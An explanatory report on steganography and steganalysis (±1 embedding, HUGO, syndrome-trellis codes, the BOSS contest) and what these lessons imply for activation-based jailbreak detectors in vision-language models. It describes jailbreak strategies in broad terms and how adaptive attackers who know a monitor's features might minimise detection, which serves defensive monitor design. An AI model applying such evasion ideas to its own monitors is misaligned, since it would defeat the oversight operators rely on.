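# Lessons from the steganalysis arms race for activation-based jailbreak detectors

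## Hidden messages, jailbreaks and how each is detected

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, now usually a digital image, so that observers do not notice the message. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide its existence. Steganalysis is the practice of examining images and trying to tell which ones carry a message. Around 2010, embedders (the people or programs that hide messages) began to take into account what detectors measured when choosing how to change an image, and steganalysts responded with detectors that measured far more.

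Companies that run AI models have a similar detection problem. A vision-language model accepts images along with text, and some users design inputs that get it to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse. One defence computes a score from the numbers inside the model while it processes an input, and flags inputs with high scores. Steganalysts have long dealt with adversaries who know what a detector measures, but it is an open question how much of their experience applies to these newer detectors.

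### Hiding a message in pixels

The usual introduction to steganography is a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who may write to each other only through a warden, Eve. They want to plan an escape, and Eve will cut off their letters if she suspects anything. Filler (2011) describes the modern version in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, a doctoral dissertation on hiding messages in digital images. Alice slightly alters an innocent photograph, the cover image, to hold her message, which produces the stego image. Bob extracts the message with a key they agreed on beforehand, without needing to see the cover image.

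In an 8-bit greyscale image, every pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose Alice and Bob read an even value as the bit 0 and an odd value as the bit 1, and Alice wants to send the bits 1, 1, 0, 0 in four pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover value | 154 | 87 | 201 | 60 |
| Bit it already holds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Message bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
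| Stego value | 153 or 155 | 87 | 200 or 202 | 60 |

Two of the pixels already hold the right bit. Alice changes each of the other two by one, up or down at random, and Bob reads the message from whether each value is odd or even. This method is called ±1 embedding. The changes are too small to see.

An older method, least significant bit replacement, also changes pixel values by at most one, but it only raises even values and only lowers odd ones, so 154 can become 155 but never 153. Values therefore swap only within fixed pairs, a statistical pattern not expected in real photographs, and steganalysts have built many accurate detectors on this asymmetry. Filler explains that ±1 embedding is much harder to detect because it chooses the direction of each change at random, which removes the asymmetry.

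The payload is the length of the message, measured in bits per pixel (bpp) for images stored as pixels. At 0.4 bpp, an image of 512 by 512 pixels holds about 105,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. JPEG files instead store the weights of wave patterns in small blocks of the image (DCT coefficients), so researchers usually measure their payload in bits per nonzero AC DCT coefficient (bpac), where "AC" excludes the weight that sets a block's average brightness. The same payload per pixel is easier to detect in a large image than in a small one, since the steganalyst has more data to work with. Filler proves, for a broad class of imperfect hiding methods, that an image four times as large can hold a message only about twice as long at the same risk of detection.

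The same payload can be embedded with more or fewer changes. On average, half of the pixels already hold the right bit, and coding can reduce the changes further. One scheme hides three bits in seven pixels by changing at most one of them. Alice therefore has some choice over which pixels to change. Modern embedders estimate how much each possible change would help a detector, then choose the changes with the lowest total. The rule that assigns this total is called the distortion function. HUGO, an embedding algorithm from 2010, derived its estimates from features that steganalysts were using at the time.

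### Steganalysis as classification

If Eve knew the exact probability of every possible cover image and every possible stego image, she could compare the two distributions directly. Call them P and Q. A standard measure of how far apart they lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln [P(z) / Q(z)],

where the sum runs over all possible images z. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and no detector can do better than chance. If it is small, every detector has to make errors. Filler shows that when D is at most ε, a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction e^−ε of the stego images. For ε = 0.1 that is 90 per cent of them. Computing features from an image can lower the divergence but never raise it, so any set of features may throw evidence away.

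However, nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs. Both sides have to estimate it from samples, and in practice steganalysis is a classification problem.

The steganalyst takes a large collection of covers and runs the embedding algorithm on copies of them with random messages, which gives her pairs of images that differ only in the hidden message. For every image she then computes features, which are numbers that should depend little on what the picture shows and a lot on whether someone has altered it. Many feature sets start from the differences between neighbouring pixels, because subtraction removes most of the scene and leaves the noise, which includes the small changes made by embedding. One well-known set, SPAM, has 686 features that record how often one small difference follows others along a row, column or diagonal. The steganalyst trains a classifier on the labelled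 pairs to turn the features into a single score. Finally, she sets a threshold, labels every image that scores above it a stego image, and tests the result on images not used in training.

Such a detector makes two kinds of error. It can flag a cover (a false alarm, with probability P_FA) or pass a stego image (a missed detection, with probability P_MD). A lower threshold trades missed detections for false alarms. Steganalysts commonly summarise the trade in one number, the total error:

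P_E = min (P_FA + P_MD) / 2,

where the minimum runs over all thresholds. Suppose that a steganalyst tests a detector on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images.

| Threshold | Covers flagged | Stego images missed | (P_FA + P_MD) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 400 | 0.225 |
| Middle | 150 | 210 | 0.180 |
| Low | 300 | 100 | 0.200 |

If no other threshold does better, P_E is 0.18. A detector that flags nothing has no false alarms but misses every message, so its P_E is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The embedder wants P_E as close to 0.5 as possible, and the steganalyst wants it near zero. The formula weights the two errors equally, as though half of all images carried messages.

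P_E is always specific to one detector. An embedder who reaches P_E = 0.5 against one set of features has shown only that those features do not reveal the message. This is a much weaker result than D = 0, because another steganalyst may detect the message using different features.

### Vision-language models and jailbreaks

A typical vision-language model has three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this design for its own models. The encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The connecting network merges each two-by-two group of vectors into one "visual token" of the length that the language model uses. The language model then treats the image much as it treats words. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026),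 the vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Researchers often test jailbreak detectors on the LLaVA family of models. One of these, LLaVA-1.5, has the same basic design, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) compares its encoder to a tokenizer for images.

The language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer receives one vector and produces a new one, called an activation, drawing on the tokens that came before. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that one current model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so it produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each token.

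Detectors often use the activations at the last token of the input. Information passes only forwards along the sequence, so this is the only position where a layer can use the whole prompt, both image and text. The model starts its answer right after this token, so a monitor can stop a response before any of it appears.

The glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to give instructions for breaking into computer systems, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the instructions anyway. Images give attackers more options. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two broad strategies. One moves the harmful content out of the text and into the picture, as lettering or a generated scene. The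 other makes small, calculated changes to an image that still looks harmless to a person. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacks in nearly the same way, into prompt manipulation and adversarial perturbation.

Liang and colleagues also distinguish between safe, unsafe and attacked inputs. A model with safety training usually answers safe inputs and refuses unsafe ones, but it also usually answers attacked inputs, even though the underlying request is unsafe. A detector is therefore most useful for attacked inputs, and it must tell them apart from the safe inputs that make up ordinary use.

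### Turning an activation into a score

An activation monitor looks for signs of an unsafe request in the model's activations, even when the model is about to comply. The simplest version uses a direction, which is a fixed vector w with as many entries as the activation e. The score is the projection of e onto w:

s = w · e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d.

For example, using three numbers instead of 4,096, let e = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The score is s = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. When w has length one, as it does here, the score measures how far the activation extends in the direction of w. The monitor flags the input when s exceeds a threshold.

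Liang and colleagues add a constant b to this score and map w · e + b to a value between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. They learn w and b separately for each layer from examples of safe and unsafe inputs. Jiang and colleagues convert the activation into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, then compare those scores with a fixed vector by cosine similarity. This is a projection divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. In the example above, the cosine is 3.6 / √14, or about 0.96.

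Researchers who build these monitors usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of P_E. The curve plots the share of malicious inputs caught against the share of benign inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one. Suppose three malicious inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The malicious input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

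For the same six scores, a threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms and misses one of the three malicious inputs, so P_E is (0 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.17. Higher is better for AUROC and lower is better for P_E, but neither can be calculated from the other. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while P_E is the average of the two error rates at the best threshold.

### What each side may know

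Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote in 2015 that adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier err, are "a sort of accidental steganography". *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) built on this remark and used steganalysts' features to detect such inputs. This report draws a narrower parallel, between steganalysis and activation monitoring. A steganalyst computes features from an image, and an activation monitor computes a score from activations. In both cases an adversary may know which quantities the detector uses and may shape the input to evade it. The person hiding a message must do this while keeping the message readable, and the jailbreak's author must still get the forbidden answer.

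In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Steganographers adopted this principle, but Beneš and Böhme (2024) point out in *Kerckhoffs in Prison* that the original cover must also stay secret, because a steganalyst who has it can compare it with the image in front of her. Against least significant bit replacement, she would miss a message of m bits with probability 2^−m, since she fails only if every bit already matches the cover. For ten bits that is about one time in a thousand. The usual assumption is that the steganalyst knows the embedding algorithm and the length of the message, and can get as many other images as she likes from the source that Alice uses. A steganalyst in the field may have none of these. If she trains her detector on photographs from the wrong cameras, for instance, the source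 mismatch raises its error rates.

Steganalysts publish their features, so a cautious steganalyst assumes that embedders have read the papers. The designer of an activation monitor can make the same assumption about attackers. NIST grades an attacker's knowledge at three levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and NIST's examples include one who knows the features that a classifier uses but not the classifier itself. Many embedders were in that position. How much an attacker knows about a system with an activation monitor depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its activations for any input, whereas a customer of a hosted service sees only its replies.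 The monitor's direction and threshold are separate from the weights, and the operator may or may not manage to keep them private. The operator knows the model and past attacks but doesn't know what the next attack will be.

Knowledge matters only if the attacker uses it. A static attacker designs the input for its main purpose alone, while an adaptive attacker also takes the detector into account. An attacker can know everything about the model and still be static with respect to the detector, as in an early experiment by Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018). *Detecting Adversarial Examples* tested a filter of the kind used in early steganalysis, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours, on images of handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier. The filter flagged none of the unaltered images. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it caught 53 per cent of the altered images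 when each pixel could change by up to 0.10, and all of them at 0.20. When the images targeted a classifier that had been trained on such attacks to resist them, the filter caught only 5 per cent at 0.30 and 57 per cent at 0.37.

The attack in this experiment used full knowledge of the classifier but did not take the filter into account. Schöttle and colleagues argue that one image could hardly defeat both the filter and a hardened classifier, but they did not test an attack that tried, so their detection rates apply only to a static attacker. NIST observes that defences against attacks on machine learning have a history of doing well against weak adversaries and then failing against stronger ones, and it asks designers to test new defences against strong adaptive attacks.

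## How steganographers minimised distortion in the detector's features

The first embedders who tried to defeat statistical detectors preserved one simple property of the cover image. OutGuess, which Niels Provos published in 2001, preserves the histogram of a JPEG file's DCT coefficients, the count of how often each value occurs. The program hides the message in some coefficients and reserves others for corrections. If the message turns thirty more 4s into 5s than 5s into 4s, OutGuess restores the histogram by turning thirty unused 5s into 4s.

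However, a histogram doesn't record how neighbouring values are related. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph leaves its histogram unchanged. Once steganalysts began to measure the relationships between neighbouring values, preserving the histogram exactly gave little protection.

Andreas Westfeld's F5 algorithm keeps the image's histogram plausible but does not preserve it exactly. When a coefficient holds the wrong bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero. Filler explains that the stego image then has the histogram of a photograph saved at a slightly lower quality.

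In 2008 Jan Kodovský and Jessica Fridrich extended repairs from the histogram to all the features that a detector uses. Their Feature-Correction Method embeds the message, then makes extra changes that bring the features back towards their values in the cover image without disturbing the bits that Bob will read. It cannot restore the features exactly because they overlap. A single coefficient contributes to the histogram and to several counts of neighbouring values, so repairing one feature alters others. The method therefore aims to bring the features close enough to the cover's that a classifier cannot reliably distinguish the two images.

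Repairs add more changes to the image than the message needs, and each change may disturb statistics that are not among the detector's features. HUGO makes no extra changes. Its distortion function, based on a much enlarged version of the SPAM features, steers the message towards pixels where a change barely affects those features.

### What SPAM features measure

SPAM stands for "subtractive pixel adjacency matrix". To compute the features, a steganalyst first subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. Going from left to right along a row of pixels z, the differences are d_j = z_j − z_{j+1}. She then estimates how likely each difference is, given the two before it:

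M(k₁, k₂, k₃) = Pr(d_{j+2} = k₁ | d_{j+1} = k₂, d_j = k₃).

In a row with the values 52, 53, 53, 51, 52, 52, 51, subtracting each value from the one before it gives the differences −1, 0, 2, −1, 0, 1. The pair "−1, then 0" occurs twice, followed once by 2 and once by 1, so 2 and 1 each get an estimated probability of one half after that pair.

The steganalyst repeats this over the whole image in eight directions: both ways along the rows, the columns and the two diagonals. In an 8-bit image, each difference can range from −255 to 255, so there are 511³, or more than 133 million, possible sequences of three. Most never occur in a given photograph, so SPAM keeps only sequences in which all three differences lie between −T and T. With the usual T = 3, each difference has seven possible values, which gives 7³ = 343 sequences. Averaging the four directions along rows and columns gives one set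 of 343 numbers, and averaging the four diagonal directions gives another, for 686 features in total.

These features respond to ±1 embedding because the noise in neighbouring pixels of a photograph is related, and random embedding changes do not follow this pattern. Filler notes that noise is independent from pixel to pixel in the raw output of a camera's sensor, but becomes related when the camera fills in missing colours and sharpens the image. If four neighbouring pixels all have the value 100, the differences between them are (0, 0, 0). If Alice raises the second pixel to 101, the differences become (−1, 1, 0). One such change is not evidence of embedding, but thousands of them make runs of zeros rarer and small zigzags more common than in an unaltered photograph.

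### HUGO's distortion function

Pevný, Filler and Bas (2010) introduced HUGO ("highly undetectable stego") in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. HUGO's distortion function is a weighted sum of the differences between the cover image's features and the stego image's features.

HUGO's features describe the same sequences of three differences as SPAM's, but each feature is a co-occurrence, the share of all positions in the image at which a particular triple appears. SPAM's conditional probabilities are unstable for rare sequences. If a pair of differences occurs only once in an image, the difference that follows it has a probability of 1, and changing one pixel can reduce that probability to 0, while the corresponding co-occurrence barely changes.

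Let A(d₁, d₂, d₃) be the frequency of a triple along rows and columns, and B(d₁, d₂, d₃) its frequency along diagonals. The distortion between a cover image X and a stego image Y is the weighted L1 distance, a weighted sum of absolute differences:

D(X, Y) = Σ w(d₁, d₂, d₃) × ( |A_X − A_Y| + |B_X − B_Y| ),

where the sum runs over all triples with entries between −T and T. The weight of a triple is

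w(d₁, d₂, d₃) = 1 / (√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) + 1).

| Triple | Square root | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 1/6 |
| (60, 60, 30) | 90 | 1/91 |

Triples near zero come from smooth parts of the picture, such as sky or a painted wall. They are so common that a steganalyst can measure their frequencies precisely, and even a small shift may reveal the embedding. Triples like (60, 60, 30) come from gravel, foliage and other rough textures. Each is rare, and its frequency varies so much between photographs that a few more or fewer are hard to detect.

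In the flat row of 100s above, the change removes one (0, 0, 0) triple and adds one (−1, 1, 0) triple, so the distortion, in units of one triple, is 1 + 1/(√2 + 1), or about 1.41. A rough row with the values 100, 160, 100, 130 has the differences (−60, 60, −30). If Alice raises the second pixel to 161, the triple becomes (−61, 61, −30), and the distortion is 1/91 + 1/92.3, or about 0.022. The distortion in the flat row is roughly 65 times as large.

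HUGO adds up such contributions for every triple that contains the pixel, in all directions. A pixel on a clean edge gets an intermediate total. The differences across the edge are large, but those along it are small, so changing the pixel still disturbs some heavily weighted triples.

### Why the embedder can use twelve million features

HUGO sets T to 90, while SPAM uses 3. Each difference can then take 181 values, from −90 to 90, which gives 181³ triples. With one set for rows and columns and another for diagonals, the feature space has 2 × 181³ = 11,859,482 dimensions, about 17,000 times as many as SPAM has.

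A steganalyst in 2010 could not have trained a detector on all 11.9 million features. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 2.1 million triples across all eight directions, so at least 82 per cent of its features must be zero. The steganalyst has to learn from examples how each feature behaves in covers and in stego images. With some ten thousand training images and millions of features that are mostly zero, a classifier can easily find accidental patterns that separate the training images perfectly but are useless on new ones.

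The embedder has the cover image and knows exactly what the stego image would look like, so she only has to calculate the distance between their features. She doesn't need to know how those features vary across photographs in general, although the weights contain a rough guess at that variation.

The calculation also takes little compute. A triple of differences involves four pixels, so in each of the eight directions a pixel belongs to at most four triples, or 32 in all. When the pixel changes, each of these triples moves from one position in the feature space to another, so the embedder needs to update at most 64 of the 11.9 million numbers.

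Pevný and colleagues considered a model of this size necessary to avoid known security weaknesses. If HUGO had stopped at T = 3, its distortion function would have assigned zero distortion to many changes in rough areas. The algorithm would have concentrated its changes there, and a steganalyst could have found them by looking at slightly larger differences. With T = 90, the function assigns those changes a small but nonzero distortion.

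### Carrying the message with the cheapest changes

The distortion function measures how much distortion results from changing each pixel alone. Alice would like to put her whole message in the pixels where changes cause the least distortion. But Bob must find the message without the cover image, and he cannot reliably calculate which pixels those were before she changed some of them.

Syndrome coding solves this problem. Instead of reading one bit from each pixel, Bob reads each bit from a group of pixels, by checking whether the number of odd values in the group is even (0) or odd (1). The scheme that hides three bits in seven pixels uses these groups:

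- bit 1 comes from pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- bit 2 comes from pixels 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- bit 3 comes from pixels 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose that all seven cover pixels are even, so Bob would read 0, 0, 0, and Alice wants to send 1, 0, 0. She can change either pixel 1, which belongs only to the first group, or pixels 4 and 5 together. Changing pixels 4 and 5 flips the first bit once and the third bit twice, leaving the third unchanged. Filler uses the same example to show that several sets of changes carry the same message. The following distortion values for changing pixels 1 to 7 are invented for illustration: 1.00, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.50.

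| Pixels changed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.25 |
| 6 and 7 | 1.10 |

Twelve other sets of three to six changes also carry the message, but none has a total distortion below 0.25. Alice therefore changes pixels 4 and 5, since two changes in rough areas add less distortion than one in a smooth area. Bob needs to know only the groups, not the distortion values, and he and Alice can agree on the groups in advance.

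Embedders had used this freedom before HUGO, with simpler measures of distortion. Modified Matrix Embedding, a method for JPEG images by Kim and colleagues, starts from an uncompressed image and uses the rounding errors from JPEG compression. A coefficient of 2.45 would normally round to 2, and making it 3 increases the error only from 0.45 to 0.55. For a coefficient of 2.02, the error would grow from 0.02 to 0.98. The method picks the set of changes with the lowest total error, even if that means changing more coefficients. The steganalyst sees only the rounded values and cannot tell which coefficients were near a rounding boundary.

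Blocks of seven pixels are too short to use the costs well, because a block that lies entirely in the sky still has to carry its three bits. Alice would do better to treat the whole image as one block. But in a 512 by 512 pixel image with a payload of 0.4 bpp, about 2^157,000 sets of changes carry the same message, so she cannot try them all.

Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler developed with Jan Judas and Jessica Fridrich, make the search manageable by arranging the groups in a regular, overlapping pattern. Each pixel affects at most h consecutive message bits, where h is small. Alice goes through the pixels in order, and at each step only h bits are still open to change by later pixels. These bits have 2^h possible states. For each state, she keeps the set of changes that reaches it with the least distortion and discards the others, since a route to the same state with more distortion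 can never become the better choice later. Once no remaining pixel can affect a bit, she also discards every state in which that bit is wrong. At the end, she traces the surviving route with the least distortion backwards to find which pixels to change.

This procedure is a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which engineers use to decode noisy radio signals. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of pixels and doubles each time h increases by one. With h = 10, a value that Filler used when designing the codes, Alice compares 1,024 states at each step, and a computer can do this for a million pixels.

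Information theory gives a lower limit on the average distortion for any payload. When each pixel can either stay or change, and pixel i costs ρ_i, an ideal code changes it with probability

π_i = e^(−λρ_i) / (1 + e^(−λρ_i)).

The number λ is the same for all pixels, and Alice sets it so that the image holds exactly her message. A pixel that changes with probability π can carry h(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂ (1 − π) bits. For λ = 3, the formula gives these values for three pixels whose costs are the three weights calculated earlier.

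| Cost | Chance of a change | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.28 |
| 1/6 | 38% | 0.96 |
| 1/91 | 49% | almost 1 |

The rough pixels carry nearly as much as they can, while the smooth one rarely changes. Syndrome-trellis codes come close to this limit for many kinds of distortion function, so Filler recommends them as a ready-made tool that leaves steganographers free to focus on choosing the costs. A researcher who only wants to test a distortion function can skip the coding and change each pixel at random with probability π_i. This simulates a perfect code, and the resulting images are slightly harder to detect than those from a real one. Nakajima (2020), in *Syndrome Trellis Codes for sampling*, combined the codes with a statistical model of the cover to draw random stego objects from the model that hold the message.

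The codes treat the total distortion as the sum of the distortions from each change, but in HUGO this is only approximately true. Neighbouring pixels share some triples, so if Alice changes two of them, the second change may add to the effect of the first or partly undo it. HUGO calculates the distortion from each change as if it were the only one and uses the code to choose the pixels. It then corrects for some of the interaction. As in ±1 embedding, a change up and a change down carry the same bit, so HUGO goes through the chosen pixels one at a time and changes each in the direction that gives the lower distortion, given the changes already made.

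Filler also worked out a more general solution, which he calls the Gibbs construction because he borrowed it from statistical physics. If each pixel interacts only with the four next to it, the pixels can be coloured like a chessboard so that no two of the same colour interact. Alice can embed part of the message in the black pixels, recalculate how much distortion changing each white pixel would add, and embed the rest in the white ones. Within each set, the total distortion is then exactly the sum of the distortions from the individual changes. When diagonal neighbours also interact, she needs four sets.

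### HUGO against ±1 embedding

Pevný and colleagues compared HUGO with ±1 embedding, also known as LSB matching, on greyscale photographs from BOWS2, a database that steganographers often used at the time. HUGO could hide a message seven times as long at the same level of security. For example, if ±1 embedding reached a given detection error at 0.05 bits per pixel, HUGO would reach it at 0.35. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, those rates correspond to messages of about 1.6 and 11 kilobytes.

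This is a big gain, given that neither method changes any pixel by more than one. However, ±1 embedding changes smooth and rough areas alike, so any embedder that takes content into account can easily beat it.

The standard detector around 2010 was a support vector machine trained on SPAM or similar features. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two classes of points with the widest gap, or margin. HUGO's designers built their distortion function by enlarging the kind of feature set these detectors used, so they were testing HUGO against detectors they expected it to evade well. The factor of seven applies only to detectors of that kind.

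### Learning the costs from a classifier

The designers of HUGO chose its weights by judgement. They had good reason to give less weight to large differences, but no particular reason to make the weight one over the length of the triple rather than, say, one over its square. In 2011 Filler and Fridrich proposed having a computer find the costs by trial and error, a method known as MOD ("model optimised distortion").

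They began with a formula for the costs that had adjustable parameters. In outline, the cost of changing a pixel is a sum over its neighbours, and each neighbour contributes an amount that depends on how much the two pixels differ. HUGO's designers fixed such amounts in advance, whereas here they are free parameters. The search for good values then goes round in a loop:

1. Choose values for the parameters and calculate the cost of every pixel.
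2. Embed random messages in a small set of cover images, at a fixed payload.
3. Compute the features of the covers and of the stego images.
4. Train a simple classifier on the features and measure how well it separates the two groups.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the separation worse, and start again.

The total error P_E, the obvious measure for the fourth step, is slow to compute. In Filler's standard set-up, the steganalyst tries every combination of eight values for one setting of the support vector machine and seven for another, with five rounds of training and testing for each. That takes 280 training runs before she trains the final classifier, and the search needs a new evaluation every time the parameters change. P_E is also based on a count of mistakes, so with few images it changes in jumps and often stays the same after a small improvement.

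Filler and Fridrich used the margin instead. A linear support vector machine finds a vector w by minimising

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i (w · f_i + b))²,

where f_i holds the features of image i, y_i is +1 for a stego image and −1 for a cover, b is a constant, and C sets the penalty for images on the wrong side of the margin. The width of the margin is 2/‖w‖. If the two groups lie far apart, a short vector w is enough to separate them and the minimum is low. As they move closer together, w has to grow or more images end up on the wrong side, and the minimum rises.

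The simplest case has one feature, with all covers at −2 and all stego images at +2. For a large C, the best w is 0.5, the margin is 4 and the minimum is 0.125. If better costs bring the groups to −0.5 and +0.5, w rises to 2, the margin shrinks to 1 and the minimum grows to 2. The embedder therefore looks for the parameters that maximise this minimum. In each round, the steganalyst trains the classifier to widen the margin for the current costs, and the embedder then changes the costs to shrink it.

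Filler and Fridrich adjusted the parameters with the Nelder–Mead method, which tries several settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one. It needs only the result for each setting, not derivatives. They found that embedding methods with a smaller margin also tended to be harder for fully trained detectors to catch, which justified the shortcut. As few as 80 images were enough to find good parameters.

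The same approach works for JPEG images. Filler let the penalty for changing a DCT coefficient depend on other coefficients in the same and neighbouring blocks. He used the 548-feature CC-PEV set and tested the result at a payload of 0.5 bits per nonzero AC coefficient (bpac).

For images stored as pixels, the search used the 686 SPAM features with T = 3. Filler then tested the optimised algorithms with a stronger detector, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, using a larger set of 1,234 features that combined SPAM with CC-PEV. He ran the test on photographs from BOWS2, the source of the 80 images, and from BOSSBase, a separate collection, with HUGO for comparison. This was a reasonable precaution, since it could reveal costs that suited only the 80 images or only the simple classifier. But the larger feature set still contained all 686 features used in the search.

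Using a classifier in this way ties the distortion function to one feature set much more closely than HUGO's hand-made weights did. Nothing in the search penalises a change that leaves the SPAM features alone, however visible that change is in another statistic. Steganalysts later detected both HUGO and MOD by measuring statistics that their designers had not protected.

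## Why matching an incomplete feature space exposes the embedder

HUGO and MOD both try to preserve a chosen set of features, and how well this protects the embedder depends on what those features omit. Jan Kodovský and Jessica Fridrich examined this problem in their 2008 paper *On Completeness of Feature Spaces in Steganalysis*. A feature space is complete if an embedder who preserves it also preserves everything else that could reveal the message.

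The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes this more precise. With P and Q again the distributions of cover images and stego images, and P_f and Q_f the distributions of their features,

D(P_f‖Q_f) ≤ D(P‖Q).

When the left side is zero, the right side must also be zero in a complete feature space, but it can be large in an incomplete one. Nobody can prove that a set of features is complete without knowing the true distribution of photographs, so embedders have to assume that every set leaves something out.

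### Three different claims about security

When an embedder matches the features of a detector, three claims need separate evidence:

- This detector cannot find the message. A P_E near 0.5 on its features is enough to show this.
- No detector can find the message. This requires D(P‖Q) to be close to zero, which no test with a single feature set can establish.
- Another detector now finds the message more easily than it would have if the embedder had not matched the features. Showing this takes a comparison of two embedding methods, at the same payload, with the same second detector.

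An example shows how the first and last claims can both be true. Suppose an image contains 1,000 pairs of equal neighbouring values. Alice's message turns thirty 4s into 5s, each in a different pair, so the histogram shifts and thirty pairs no longer match. She then repairs the histogram by turning thirty 5s into 4s, each in a different pair that was still equal. A detector that measures only the histogram now detects no change, but one that counts unequal pairs finds sixty instead of thirty.

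HUGO makes no repairs, but minimising distortion can have a similar effect. The image has to hold the whole message, so if the distortion function makes changes less likely in one part of the image, they must become more likely elsewhere. They are most likely where the function assigns zero distortion to a change. An ideal code changes half of the pixels there, the highest share it allows.

Moving the changes from a clear sky to a gravel path in an image will make them harder for most detectors to find. But a move can expose the embedder when the new location looks safe only because the embedder's model has no features there.

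### The BOSS contest

HUGO's designers invited other researchers to attack it in a contest called BOSS ("Break Our Steganographic System"), which ran from 9 September 2010 to 10 January 2011. They published the algorithm and a large collection of photographs, BOSSbase, for training detectors. They also released 1,000 test images, some of which held a HUGO message at 0.4 bpp. They ranked entrants by the share of these images they labelled correctly, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

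Fridrich, Kodovský, Miroslav Goljan and Vojtěch Holub won with 80.3 per cent and described the attack in two papers. *Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) gives the technical details, and *Breaking HUGO* (2011) recounts the work chronologically, including the dead ends and false hopes.

The winning detector, like others built against HUGO, started from residuals, which are the differences between pixels and predictions made from their neighbours. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Non-uniform quantization in breaking HUGO*, note that the new detectors often used high-dimensional features and that all of them applied uniform quantisation to the residuals, dividing each one by the same number and rounding the result. With a step of 4, for example, residuals of 7, 8 and 9 all become 2. A few values then cover a wide range,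 so the steganalyst can include larger residuals without a huge increase in the number of features.

Better predictions also reveal changes to which HUGO assigns low distortion. Suppose a row of pixels in a smooth gradient has the values 100, 110, 120 and 130. The differences are (−10, −10, −10), which HUGO treats as moderately rough. If Alice raises the second pixel to 111, the distortion from this triple is about 0.11, compared with 1.41 for the same change in a flat row. But each inner pixel in the gradient is exactly the average of its two neighbours, so a steganalyst can predict it as well as she can predict a pixel in the flat row. If she computes z_{j−1} − 2z_j + z_{j+1} for the two inner pixels, she gets 0 and 0 before the change, and −2 and 1 after it.

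*Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (Holub, Fridrich and Denemark, 2014) uses a photograph of a building to illustrate the problem. HUGO is very likely to change pixels along the edges of the pillars and the horizontal lines above them, even though simple curves fit these edges well and large feature sets can detect changes there.

The contest disproved any claim that HUGO was undetectable at 0.4 bpp, but it did not show that HUGO was worse than the methods it replaced. When Holub and colleagues later tested several algorithms on BOSSbase with 34,671 features, HUGO was still much harder to detect than ±1 embedding, so avoiding smooth areas had helped against detectors that HUGO's designers had never seen.

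### Four histogram bins at the edge of the model

Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub returned to HUGO later in 2011, in *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to an Incomplete Cover Model*, to look for a weakness caused by the model itself. HUGO's features only cover differences between neighbouring pixels from −90 to 90, so the researchers took four bins near the edge of this range from the histogram of differences and added them to a set of 338 features.

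| Features | T in HUGO | P_E at 0.4 bpp |
|---|---|---|
| 338 features | 90 | 0.196 |
| 338 features and four bins | 90 | 0.128 |
| Four bins only | 255 | 0.498 |

The first two error rates correspond to 392 and 256 mistakes on 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images, so adding four numbers removed about a third of the mistakes.

The artefact follows from HUGO's distortion function. Consider a row with the values 190, 100, 100 and 100, whose differences form the triple (90, 0, 0), with a weight of 1/91. If Alice lowers the first pixel by one, the triple becomes (89, 0, 0), so one feature falls, another rises, and both changes add to the distortion. If she raises the pixel by one, the triple becomes (91, 0, 0), which is outside the model, so only the falling feature adds to the distortion. Counting just this triple, raising the pixel therefore causes less distortion than lowering it.

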